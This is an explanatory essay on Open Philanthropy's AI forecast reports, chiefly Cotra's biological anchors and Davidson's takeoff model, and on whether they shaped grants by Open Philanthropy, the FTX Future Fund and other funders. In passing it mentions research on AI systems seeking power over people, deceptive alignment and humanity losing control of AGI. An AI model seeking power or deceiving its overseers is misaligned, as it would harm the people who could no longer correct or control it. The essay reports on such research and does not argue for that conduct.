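# The influence of Open Philanthropy's AI forecast reports on other donors, researchers, governments and AI companies

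## What are the reports, and what do their models calculate?

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It began funding work on the risks of advanced AI in the mid-2010s. Between 2020 and 2023 its staff published several long reports on when AI might transform the world and how fast it would improve around that time, and people outside the organisation soon began using them. *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, says that the best known of the reports had probably influenced many AI safety researchers, although few people were likely to have read it in full.

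Open Philanthropy's name for such a study was a worldview investigation, meaning long research on a question that bears on which causes deserve money. The arrival date of very powerful AI is a question of this kind, since a funder who expects it in 2040 has reason to spend differently from one who expects it in 2140. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* lists the main results:

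- 2020: Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, which forecasts when an AI developer could afford to train a transformative model.
- 2021: Tom Davidson's report on semi-informative priors, which estimates the same kind of date from the history of other technologies and from the growth of research effort, with little attention to how AI works inside.
- 2021: Davidson's report on explosive growth. Rich economies have grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and Davidson finds it plausible that AI could raise that figure tenfold by 2100.
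- 2021: Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which examines whether highly capable systems would seek power over people. A shorter essay version followed in 2023.
- 2023: Davidson's takeoff model, which forecasts how long AI will take to go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it.

Carlsmith also wrote a 2020 report on the computing power of the human brain, and Cotra took some of her figures from it. Open Philanthropy states that it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagree, so any date in one of these reports is its author's own estimate.

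### Biological anchors

Cotra posted her report in September 2020 on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk. In her release note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the numbers as very much in flux and asked readers not to share the key graphics on social media. The report is more than 200 pages long, including appendices. Its technical advisers were Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic.

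Cotra wanted to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In economic terms, she pictured growth speeding up about tenfold, from 3% a year to 30%. To make the question tractable, she asked in what year some project could afford enough computation to train a single model with that kind of effect. Computation is easy to count, and it had often been the bottleneck in AI. Many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and only began to outperform others once researchers had far more computation. It is counted in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train.

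The calculation starts with the amount of computation that training would take with 2020 algorithms. That amount falls as algorithms improve, while computation gets cheaper and companies spend more on it.

The 2020 requirement is hard to estimate because nobody had trained such a model. Cotra (2020) therefore treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation went into producing it. The question has several defensible answers, and Cotra worked through six in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*.

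The smallest estimate is based on a single human lifetime. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra thought this was much too low because machines need far more training than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. She multiplied the figure by a thousand, then gave less weight to amounts of computation that companies could already have bought, arguing that if those were enough, somebody would have built transformative AI by now. The resulting median was 10²⁸ FLOP.

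The largest estimate is based on evolution. Cotra multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by the 10²¹ animals alive at any moment, and then by 10⁴ FLOP per second for each animal, assuming each has roughly the nervous system of a nematode worm. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Most of her weight lies between these, on three neural-network anchors. They suppose a model that performs about ten times as much computation as the brain for each second of experience, and that has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The formula is:

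training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the computation the model uses per second of experience. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. K × Pᵅ is the number of periods of length H that training needs. Because α is about 0.8, this number grows a little less than proportionally with the number of parameters, P.

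Cotra illustrates the calculation with a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. She gives it a size between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP a second, and a horizon of one hour. With K at 1,700, training takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ hour-long trials. Multiplying the trials by 3,600 seconds and by 10¹¹ FLOP a second gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million at her optimistic 2020 price for compute. She thought it unsurprising that nobody had paid for such a training run.

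Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was H, the effective horizon, for a transformative model. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Customer service, routine coding and factory work can be split into short pieces with quick feedback, which favours a short horizon. Human overseers can also reward a good first step without waiting years for the outcome. But a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over whole generations, so one fair test of it might take months or years. H also depends on how much of the training goes to quick skills and how much to slow ones. In one version, Cotra gives a fixed share of the data to the quickest skills, the same share of the remainder to the next quickest, and so on. The effective horizon is then 15 minutes if the share is 80%, and 4.4 years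 if it is 20%.

She split the range into three bands and kept them as separate guesses. The full set, from least computation to most, is as follows.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Model on the scale of the brain, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Same running speed, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (750 million) | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
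| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The weights are judgement calls, and Cotra acknowledged that they rest on intuitions that differ from person to person. The three anchors below the medium-horizon one hold 35% of the weight, and everything above it holds another 35%, so the median of the whole distribution is near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Readers who reject the nematode-based anchor could drop it without moving the median far. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, also notes that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the estimates.

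Next come the three trends, which Epoch AI summarises.

- Algorithms: the computation needed for a fixed result halves every two to three years, down to a floor that differs by anchor. Cotra's main evidence was a study of image classifiers in which the halving time was 16 months. She assumed slower progress on a transformative task, because nobody can yet measure progress on one directly.
- Prices: the cost of a given amount of computation halves every two and a half years or so, and levels off after a millionfold fall.
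- Spending: the budget for the largest training run climbs quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The ceiling comes from past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year in which

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ 2020 requirement ÷ gain from better algorithms since 2020

Each possible requirement is first met in a particular year, so the weights on the requirements give a probability for each year. In the 10% of cases where none of the anchors is enough, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

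*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) restated the original results as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. In 2016, before this modelling, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had argued for a similar chance, more than 10% by 2036. Epoch AI gives the model's probabilities as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The exact median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overstates the chance of an early arrival, because regulation or some other obstacle could get in the way, and understates the later chances, because by then researchers may have found approaches that do not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

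### A simplified example

Suppose the gap is 12 orders of magnitude, each of them a factor of ten. That is roughly the distance from the largest training runs of 2020, at about 10²³ FLOP, to the middle of Cotra's distribution. All the trends can go into one quantity, effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten puts the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected at 3.6 times a year. One year then closes log₁₀ 3.6, or 0.556, of an order of magnitude, and the whole gap takes

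12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 22 years

Counting from 2020, the crossing comes in about 2042.

Cotra's median is about ten years later because growth in her model slows down. After 2025, spending doubles every two years, prices halve every two and a half, and the requirement halves every two to three. Together these rates give growth of only about 2.4 to 2.6 times a year. In the five years to 2025, growth of 3.6 times a year closes 2.8 orders of magnitude of the gap. The remaining 9.2 take another 23 years at 2.5 times a year, which moves the crossing to 2048. The ceilings on spending, prices and algorithms delay it further, most of all where the requirement is largest. This is also why the curve reaches only 78% by 2100, although the six anchors together hold 90% of the weight.

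The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, an error of one order of magnitude in the anchors moves the answer by about two years. According to Epoch figures cited by Astral Codex Ten, effective compute has actually grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year. At that rate, the same 12 orders of magnitude take less than 12 years.

### The takeoff model

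In Cotra's model, algorithms and hardware improve along fixed trends, regardless of what AI can do at the time. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, instead uses growth models from economics to make progress depend on research spending, which rises as powerful AI gets closer. In Davidson's model, AI systems also automate part of the research well before they can automate all of it.

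Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* defines takeoff as the period in which AI approaches and passes human ability. He measures it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. The cognitive parts of manual jobs count too, such as working out how to fix a leak. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably put the AI to work within a year if it made this a priority. There must also be enough chips for AI to replace every worker on the task.

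Davidson's best guess is that reaching the second threshold takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as reaching the first, and the main dispute about takeoff speed is over the size of this gap. One reason to think the gap is smaller is that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. A model three times larger, with data to match, would take only about ten times the training computation. One reason to think the gap is large is that machines are fast, tireless and good at memorising, so they do some tasks superbly and may pass the 20% threshold long before they can do the rest. Davidson points out that people have automated perhaps 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, most of which was on farms, with methods that were nowhere near able to automate all of it.

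In this loop, AI takes over some of the work of AI research, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster, so the next systems can take over more of the work. Davidson expects that by the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it will do at least 20% of those in AI research, which would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. At 40%, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, the loop cuts the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of tasks by a factor of about two and a half.

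Davidson expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier example, growing by four orders of magnitude would take 5.7 years at the lower rate and two at the higher. His median estimate for the length of takeoff is about three years, with a 25% chance that it takes less than one year and an 80% chance that it takes less than ten. These estimates are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, and he warns that they are not robust. They depend on the training requirement for AGI, for which his median is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If the requirement is 10³¹ FLOP, the chance of a takeoff under three years rises from 50% to 70%.

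Including AI's contribution to research in the model also brings the forecast date for AGI forward. The median is 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten, about ten years earlier than the date from biological anchors. Davidson's dates are for when AI could do the work, and actual use would come later. If AI does what its makers intend, he expects about ten years between its deployment in 20% of economic tasks and its deployment in more than 95% of them.

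### What other people could borrow

Few readers needed all of either model. The easiest result to remember was a date. "About 2050" fits in a speech or a grant memo and still makes sense without its caveats. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's plain-language summary on his blog, Cold Takes, showed the results as a chart of probability by year and told readers they did not need to know what each curve meant.

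A forecaster could also use the method without accepting the date. One reader who commented under Cotra's release note thought her estimates of the computation required were too high, but still wanted everybody to derive their timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level) from variations on her model. The reader compared her framework to climate scientists' physical models, rather than to the extension of a temperature chart.

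Some of the reports' vocabulary also spread on its own. Open Philanthropy was already using the term "transformative AI" by 2016, but the reports attached numbers to it. Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with introducing the idea of time horizons, which forecasters now use for the length of task an AI system can complete. Davidson's thresholds let people argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff in terms of years.

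Cotra also released her spreadsheets and code so that readers could enter their own assumptions. Epoch turned Davidson's model into an online calculator that lets visitors change the training requirement or the size of the gap and see how the dates change. Someone who gets 2032 from the calculator has relied heavily on Davidson's work while rejecting his conclusion, and a search for quotations of "2043" would miss that influence.

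### Four levels of use

This kind of borrowing ranges from almost insignificant to very significant, so grading it is useful. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Mentioned | A lecturer puts the biological anchors report on a reading list. |
| Used as an input | An analyst at an energy ministry copies Cotra's spending trend into a projection of electricity demand. |
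| Given as a reason for a decision | A donor writes to friends that she is moving half her giving to AI safety because Cotra's median falls within her children's lifetimes. |
| Shown to have changed a decision | A foundation votes to leave AI out of its budget. A month later its staff brief the board on the takeoff model, and the board reverses the vote, citing the briefing in its minutes. |

The donor in the third row may sincerely believe that the report persuaded her, when she had already made up her mind and the report only gave her a respectable way to explain her decision. The foundation's minutes are better evidence because they record what the board intended before and after the briefing. But they do not establish the report's counterfactual influence, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the report had not been published. The board might have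 reversed its position that spring anyway, after its members had tried a new chatbot.

The shared-funder problem also makes the reports' influence hard to measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier review of the report, put Open Philanthropy's wealth at $20 billion and said it was probably most of the money in AI safety. Many of the people best placed to cite the reports had therefore taken grants or salaries from the organisation that published them. If ten research groups adopt Cotra's median and eight of them depend on Open Philanthropy's money, the citations alone don't show whether the report persuaded all ten, whether the funder picked eight groups that already agreed with it, or whether some of the eight cited the report because a funder likes to see its work used.

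Ten citations from groups that share a funder count for much less than ten independent judgements. A citation counts for more when it comes from someone who has no financial tie to the publisher or who acted on the forecast at their own expense. Shared funding does not prove deference, though, since grantees do contradict Open Philanthropy's staff, and a grantee may have checked the model more closely than any outsider.

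## Did the reports guide Open Philanthropy's own grants, or were they meant for others?

Cotra's research began with a question about Open Philanthropy's own budget. She explained this in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a January 2021 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy. In 2018 and early 2019 the foundation was deciding how to expand its giving. Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes, and staff had to work out which causes should get most of the increase. The arrival date of transformative AI seemed to Cotra the most urgent of several factual questions that affected that choice.

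The date of transformative AI mattered at more than one level of grantmaking. Open Philanthropy divided its money among three "worldviews", which respectively prioritised the long-term future, people alive today and animals. Within the long-term share, an early date favours work on AI over work on pandemics. An early date also strengthens the case for the long-term share as a whole, because later events are less likely to cancel the effects of work done now. The date affects tactics too, since some kinds of work produce results in three years and others take twenty.

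### The forecast Open Philanthropy already had

By 2018 the foundation had been acting for two years on Karnofsky's forecast of a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. In his 2016 blog post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that AI would probably still be one of the foundation's focus areas without this view, but that the view was important to giving AI as high a priority as he planned. (A commenter quoted the passage in a 2025 LessWrong debate, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*.) So a forecast influenced the budget four years before the biological anchors report.

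Karnofsky's evidence for it was weak. He relied most on conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He described them as close friends who were early in their careers and not a representative sample of researchers, and he acknowledged the risk of relying on them too heavily. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that her project was partly an attempt to rely less on those conversations.

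Her estimate for 2036 was between 12% and 15%. Before the research she would have guessed 20% or 25%, and several colleagues' best guesses were also higher than her result. The research moved her towards later dates, but her estimate was still above Karnofsky's 10%.

This makes the report's influence on the budget hard to judge from outside. If Cotra had found a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2036, Karnofsky would have lost his main reason for giving AI extra priority, and the money might have gone elsewhere. Her estimate was consistent with his, so the plan could stay the same. The spending record would look the same whether senior staff had studied her report closely and been reassured or had never read it.

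### From two readers to an academic audience

Cotra's intended audience changed while she was writing. She said that early on it was mostly herself and Karnofsky, and that she was checking the advisers' argument that training a brain-sized model would become affordable within a couple of decades. In *AMA*, a question session on the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, Cotra (2021) recalled finding that advisers believed different versions of this argument, involving very different amounts of computation. Those versions became the biological anchors.

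She had an internal draft by November 2019. In January 2020 she started again, this time writing for readers who knew nothing of the earlier discussions, and the public version came out that September. She told 80,000 Hours that much of it was framed to convince sceptical academics that very capable AI might plausibly arrive soon.

That audience affected what went into the report. Cotra described a habit of "defensive writing". Because she knew machine-learning experts would read the report, she would write ten pages of sound introductory theory that had little to do with her main point, and she had to work to keep this padding out. The effective horizon length mattered far more to the result, but it rested on intuition and wasn't in any textbook. OpenAI released GPT-3 before she had finished, and some of the academics she had hoped to persuade began to argue that her dates were too late.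 She wished she had published while people were still telling her it could never happen.

She also changed her mind about the report's purpose. She found it stressful to be responsible for the right number, so she came to see her job as building a clear model that the next person could fill with their own numbers. Such a model is more useful to other forecasters than to a budget committee, which needs the number itself.

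Davidson's takeoff model followed a similar course. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* who had worked on the model's engineering said that the basic model and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking how robust the results were before the report came out in January 2023. Some of this work must have improved the forecast, which would help the foundation's staff as well as other readers. But staff who wanted only a rough figure for planning could have had one about a year before the public did.

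Karnofsky used Cotra's work to argue with people outside the organisation. In March 2022 he emailed the economist Tyler Cowen, whose agreement would not have directly affected Open Philanthropy's budget. Cowen posted the email on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). In it, Karnofsky compared the subject to climate science, where specialists argue over parameters that nobody can estimate well, yet the broad conclusions still deserve attention. He said the biological anchors analysis could likewise be run in many ways without changing the broad picture.

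The reports were meant for others only in a limited sense. Cotra had specialists in mind, and she asked people to keep the key graphics off social media, which would be a strange request from someone trying to spread a forecast date as widely as possible.

Very few people at Open Philanthropy read the reports. In 2021 Cotra said that three or four people there had thought seriously about AI timelines, and only about two had studied them in depth. Colleagues who wrote long reports were often disappointed that few people read them beyond their manager and a small set of decision-makers. A report with few readers can still affect a budget if those readers set it.

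### What limited the grants

The forecast date could change the budget because Cotra expected the best opportunities to reduce AI risk to come roughly five to ten years before transformative AI. Earlier than that, people know less about what will be needed, and few researchers want to work on the problem. Later, so much money may have entered the field that one more donor adds little. In the interview, she gave a median of 2055, which would make 2045 to 2050 the best years to spend. With a median of 2032, the best years would be 2022 to 2027, and a foundation reading that forecast in 2021 would have to start finding grantees at once.

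One participant in the 2021 question session, whose own median was 2032, asked whether persuading everyone of that date would change much. Cotra replied that it would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities, and added that staff were working on projects that could convince them of much shorter timelines than her report's. Her reply is good evidence that the foundation's leaders cared about the date. She gave it within five months of publishing the report, and she was not defending her own work, since a much earlier date would have meant that the report was wrong.

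Cotra was speaking about priorities across whole causes, and she pointed out that she did research rather than grantmaking. By 2024, however, she was leading the foundation's technical AI safety grantmaking, according to her later interview with 80,000 Hours. She brought the thinking behind the report to grant decisions, but she had shortened her timelines by then, so the 2020 figures are a poor guide to the views she applied.

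In 2021, however, the foundation struggled to find enough good things to fund. Cotra explained this using the idea of the "last dollar". If each extra dollar does a little less good than the one before, the last dollar a foundation ever spends does the least good, and anything more cost-effective than that is worth funding now. She roughly estimated the last dollar's value from the cost-effectiveness of a very large programme to speed up vaccines and treatments for new diseases, which came to about $200 trillion per world saved. At that rate, $2 billion would lower the chance of losing the world by one in 100,000.

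Work on AI risk already looked better than this, and the estimate had no effect on near-term spending, because a shortage of suitable grantees was limiting it. An earlier date for transformative AI would also have had little effect on individual grants. It would have made good AI safety projects more valuable, but they were already going to be funded. An earlier date could have affected how much effort the foundation put into creating new projects.

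The choice among projects depended heavily on the researchers involved. When asked what kinds of AI safety work the foundation would like to see more of, Cotra guessed that grantmakers would be most excited by senior researchers with strong records who could supervise newcomers. That judgement about a researcher is much the same whether the median forecast is 2040 or 2060.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from the winter of 2020–21, lists 37 grants that the foundation made at least partly for their effect on AI policy and institutions. Twenty date from 2015 to 2019, before Cotra released her report. Spending rose and fell sharply from year to year, depending on how much time staff had and especially on which opportunities they happened to find.

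The post credits Cotra once, for the wording of a definition of transformative AI, which counts only as a mention on the four-level scale. Its discussion of what to fund is mostly about the danger of doing harm. If a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If there is also a 20% chance that it does 100 units of damage, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. Policy work often carries a risk of harm because, for example, nobody knows whether tighter regulation would make AI safer or move it to countries with lower standards. This calculation doesn't include a date for the arrival of transformative AI. The whole programme assumes that transformative AI could come within decades, but that assumption came from Karnofsky in 2016.

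### The AI Worldviews Contest

In late 2022 the foundation tried to get outsiders to change its mind. Open Philanthropy (2022) said that it wanted to keep testing its arguments about AI, and that it would run a contest modelled on one that another funder, the Future Fund, had started that year. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, opened it on 10 March 2023 with $225,000 for six essays. Entrants could address one of two questions:

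1. What is the probability that somebody develops AGI by 1 January 2043?
2. If somebody develops AGI by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of such a system?

The rules (Open Philanthropy, 2023) gave 67% of the weight to considerations that changed a judge's beliefs and 33% to clarifying the concepts involved. The judges were anonymous staff, whose own probabilities ranged from about 10% to about 45% on the first question and from about 5% to about 50% on the second. Two and a half years after Cotra's report, then, the foundation had no shared date that it could have used directly to set a budget.

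The philosopher David Thorstad objected that drawing all the judges from one organisation risked groupthink, and asked for outside judges. The organisers replied that they had considered and rejected this, because they wanted the entries to update their own thinking and outsiders could not easily represent their point of view. That reasoning makes sense if the foundation wanted to know whether its working assumptions were wrong, but it would be a poor defence if the contest was about public credibility.

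The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) named the six winners that September in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two $50,000 top prizes for arguing that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years. The other five winning essays, including *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dealt with risk. The Forecasting Research Institute received a separate $75,000 for a tournament on existential risks, which Schukraft described as the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI.

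A reader then asked how much Open Philanthropy had changed its views. Schukraft replied that he would not interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even for the staff who had judged them. Other commenters on the announcement asked which essays had changed which judges' minds, and one was upset that the foundation seemed to be playing down the danger just as it became urgent. Neither the announcement nor Schukraft's reply names a grant that changed. The foundation did recommend $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute's future research, but that was in December 2022, before the contest opened.

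The clearest attempt to connect forecasts to the foundation's thinking changed beliefs modestly, according to the organiser, and led to no reported change in spending.

### The 2025 argument over who controlled the money

The strongest claim that the reports steered grants comes from a critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety group. He had long thought Cotra's dates were too late. In December 2025, he wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) that he believed a 30-year median and a low estimate of the danger had been "in control of funding". He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the reports by Cotra and Carlsmith represented the foundation's view, and that a worldview roughly like this would decide MIRI's chances of a grant.

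If Yudkowsky remembers correctly, staff themselves cited the reports as a reason for funding decisions, which is the third level of use. He gives neither names nor a date, and he acknowledges that he was an outsider who had largely stopped engaging with the foundation. He also invited people to prove him wrong by showing that someone who expected earlier AI or a greater danger had held real power over substantial funding before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Evidence that the foundation had merely tolerated such people would not count.

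One detailed reply appears to be by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. He estimated that most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and greater danger than Yudkowsky described. Many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios, he said, and many also expected them, citing Karnofsky's 2016 post as a public example.

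A donor who expects transformative AI late may still have good reason to plan for it early. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that her median forecast is 2050 or later, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and an 85% chance of later or never. She thinks a grant would do ten times as much good if AI comes early, because few other people will have prepared. The early case then contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to the grant's expected value and the later case 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so nearly two thirds of the value comes from the early case. She should therefore fund work that prepares for AI by 2036. Moving her median to 2060 would barely affect this choice if the 15% stayed the same.

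Cotra's median probably had little influence on technical grants, which answers one of Yudkowsky's points. But part of his complaint stands, because the chance that transformative AI would arrive early did matter, and her report was the foundation's most careful estimate of that chance.

A second long reply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accepts more of Yudkowsky's description. Its writer agreed that the foundation's views around 2020 could fairly be described as a median AI timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin, but doubted, for the same reason as Shlegeris, that these beliefs had much effect on technical grants. The writer had been at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley while Open Philanthropy was funding it. These details fit Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at CHAI and now works on AGI safety at DeepMind, according to his EA Forum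 profile.

In the same reply, the writer remembered no effort by the foundation to promote its forecasts, and thought that staff published the reports to improve public discussion. At CHAI, the writer once asked a visitor from Open Philanthropy for their opinion on a question, and the visitor refused to give it so that grantees would not adjust their beliefs to match the funder's. A funder that wanted its grantees to adopt a particular date would be unlikely to do this. The writer acknowledged that some communities deferred to the foundation anyway, but more because of its reputation for good thinking than because of its money.

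People who had known the organisation from Oxford gave similar accounts. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post on the EA Forum, the philosopher William MacAskill recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. Owen Cotton-Barratt saw the reports as earnest attempts to find out what was true and to share the reasoning so that others could engage with it. He thought the writers' employment by a big funder was somewhat confounding, but that having the discussion at all mattered more. Yudkowsky agreed that the writers were earnest, but objected that they had not protected their beliefs from the influence of funders and friends, and had ended up with conclusions he considered absurd.

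Two other recollections from the LessWrong discussion suggest that the published forecasts don't reliably explain the foundation's grants. One commenter described a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with the foundation or advised it. They took short timelines seriously but wanted this kept private, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important without hearing that it was dangerous. Another commenter said that, according to the foundation's write-up of a grant to MIRI, it had considered amounts from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lowest because of the signal it would send. Concern about that signal may have reduced the grant by up to $1 million, whatever the staff believed about timelines.

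Yudkowsky also cited the contest as evidence, writing in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the foundation had predictably given all the money to critics who argued for longer timelines and lower risk. Schukraft's explanation had been that the best challenges to the judges' worldview would naturally be more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. This doesn't fully explain the result, because some panellists put the chance of AGI by 2043 as low as 10%, and a good essay arguing for 60% would have challenged them too. The prizes suggest which kind of challenge the judges found most useful, but they are weak evidence about the foundation's grants.

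### How much weight the testimony can bear

Nearly everyone who has spoken about this had a stake in it. Cotra wrote the main report, and in 2021 she was talking to an organisation funded by her employer, Open Philanthropy. Shah, if the second reply is his, had worked at a centre that Open Philanthropy also funded. Yudkowsky was seeking money from Open Philanthropy and disagreed with its forecasts.

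Another problem with the 2025 recollections is that they describe events from three to nine years earlier, and AI had advanced quickly since then. By 2025, having planned for early AI looked far-sighted, so people close to the foundation had a reason to remember doing so. Yudkowsky had the opposite incentive, since his criticism is more serious if forecasts of late AI determined how the foundation spent its money. Cotra's statements from early 2021 and documents from the time, such as Karnofsky's post and the list of governance grants, deserve more weight than either side's memories.

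These older sources suggest that the reports served both purposes, and that the outside audience mattered more at the end than at the beginning. Open Philanthropy commissioned the biological anchors report to help divide its money, and Cotra's estimate for 2036 supported a priority that Karnofsky had already set. In that role, the report was an input, which is the second level of use. The foundation could have taken the estimate from the internal draft, and much of the later work went into making the argument clear and defensible to people who had no say in the budget. Individual grants seem to have depended mainly on who was available to do good work.

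There is no known grant that Open Philanthropy made, refused or resized because of Cotra's or Davidson's figures. The best test would be to compare the foundation's internal budget plans from just before and just after November 2019, when Cotra finished her first draft. If the share planned for AI changed and the later plan cited her draft, the report influenced the budget more than the public record shows.

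## Did other donors rely on the reports?

Most other donors did not have Open Philanthropy's internal drafts or specialists, so the published reports could change their views more. The clearest public example is the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues launched in early 2022 with wealth from FTX, their cryptocurrency exchange. That September, the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for new analysis that substantially changed its beliefs about AI.

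### The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize

Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, wrote in the announcement that AI was one of its top priorities, but that its interest depended on hard judgement calls that too few people had scrutinised. The fund had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI. He thought it really possible that the whole concern was a "misguided sideshow", and also possible that the fund should focus on AI even more. Learning that either was true would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

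He published three probabilities, with the changes that would earn the largest prizes.

| Proposition | Current probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If somebody develops AGI by 2070, humanity goes extinct or loses much of its potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Somebody develops AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
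| Somebody develops AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

He defined AGI as AI systems that could do any person's job for $25 an hour or less, or systems that transformed the economy as deeply as those would. The probabilities were his own and not necessarily those of his team or the fund's donors. Staff would judge the entries, but if a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the large prizes, the fund would pay at least $200,000.

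Beckstead chose high thresholds because large changes of belief would have much clearer consequences for the fund's work. The thresholds give a rough idea of how much a forecast had to change before the fund changed its spending. An essay that raised the estimated chance of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 30% would have fallen well short of the threshold, despite increasing the estimate by half.

The fund also offered $200,000 for any work that became the standard reference on one of the three questions. Beckstead named five earlier works that would have qualified: a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Cotra's biological anchors report, Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and Karnofsky's blog series on the "most important century". Open Philanthropy's staff had written the last three. The list is good evidence that Beckstead admired these works. But a work could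 win this prize without moving the fund's probabilities past any threshold, so the list doesn't show whether any of the five had changed his mind or his grants.

In explaining his own numbers for the risk of catastrophe, he said he found Carlsmith's estimates reasonable, if perhaps somewhat low overall. He also said he would probably change his view if somebody convinced him that the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises should be much higher or lower. Carlsmith's report was therefore an input to his view, which is the second level of use.

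On AGI timelines, he cited Davidson's report on semi-informative priors, which gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and Carlsmith's report on the computing power of the brain. He had long believed the main point of each report and was citing the version he liked best. His view of how much computation AGI would need was roughly "I dunno", and he gave equal weight to each order of magnitude from the brain's computation up to a few orders below evolution's. He added that Cotra had considered the question much more deeply and reached a similar conclusion, so her report supported a guess he could have made without it.

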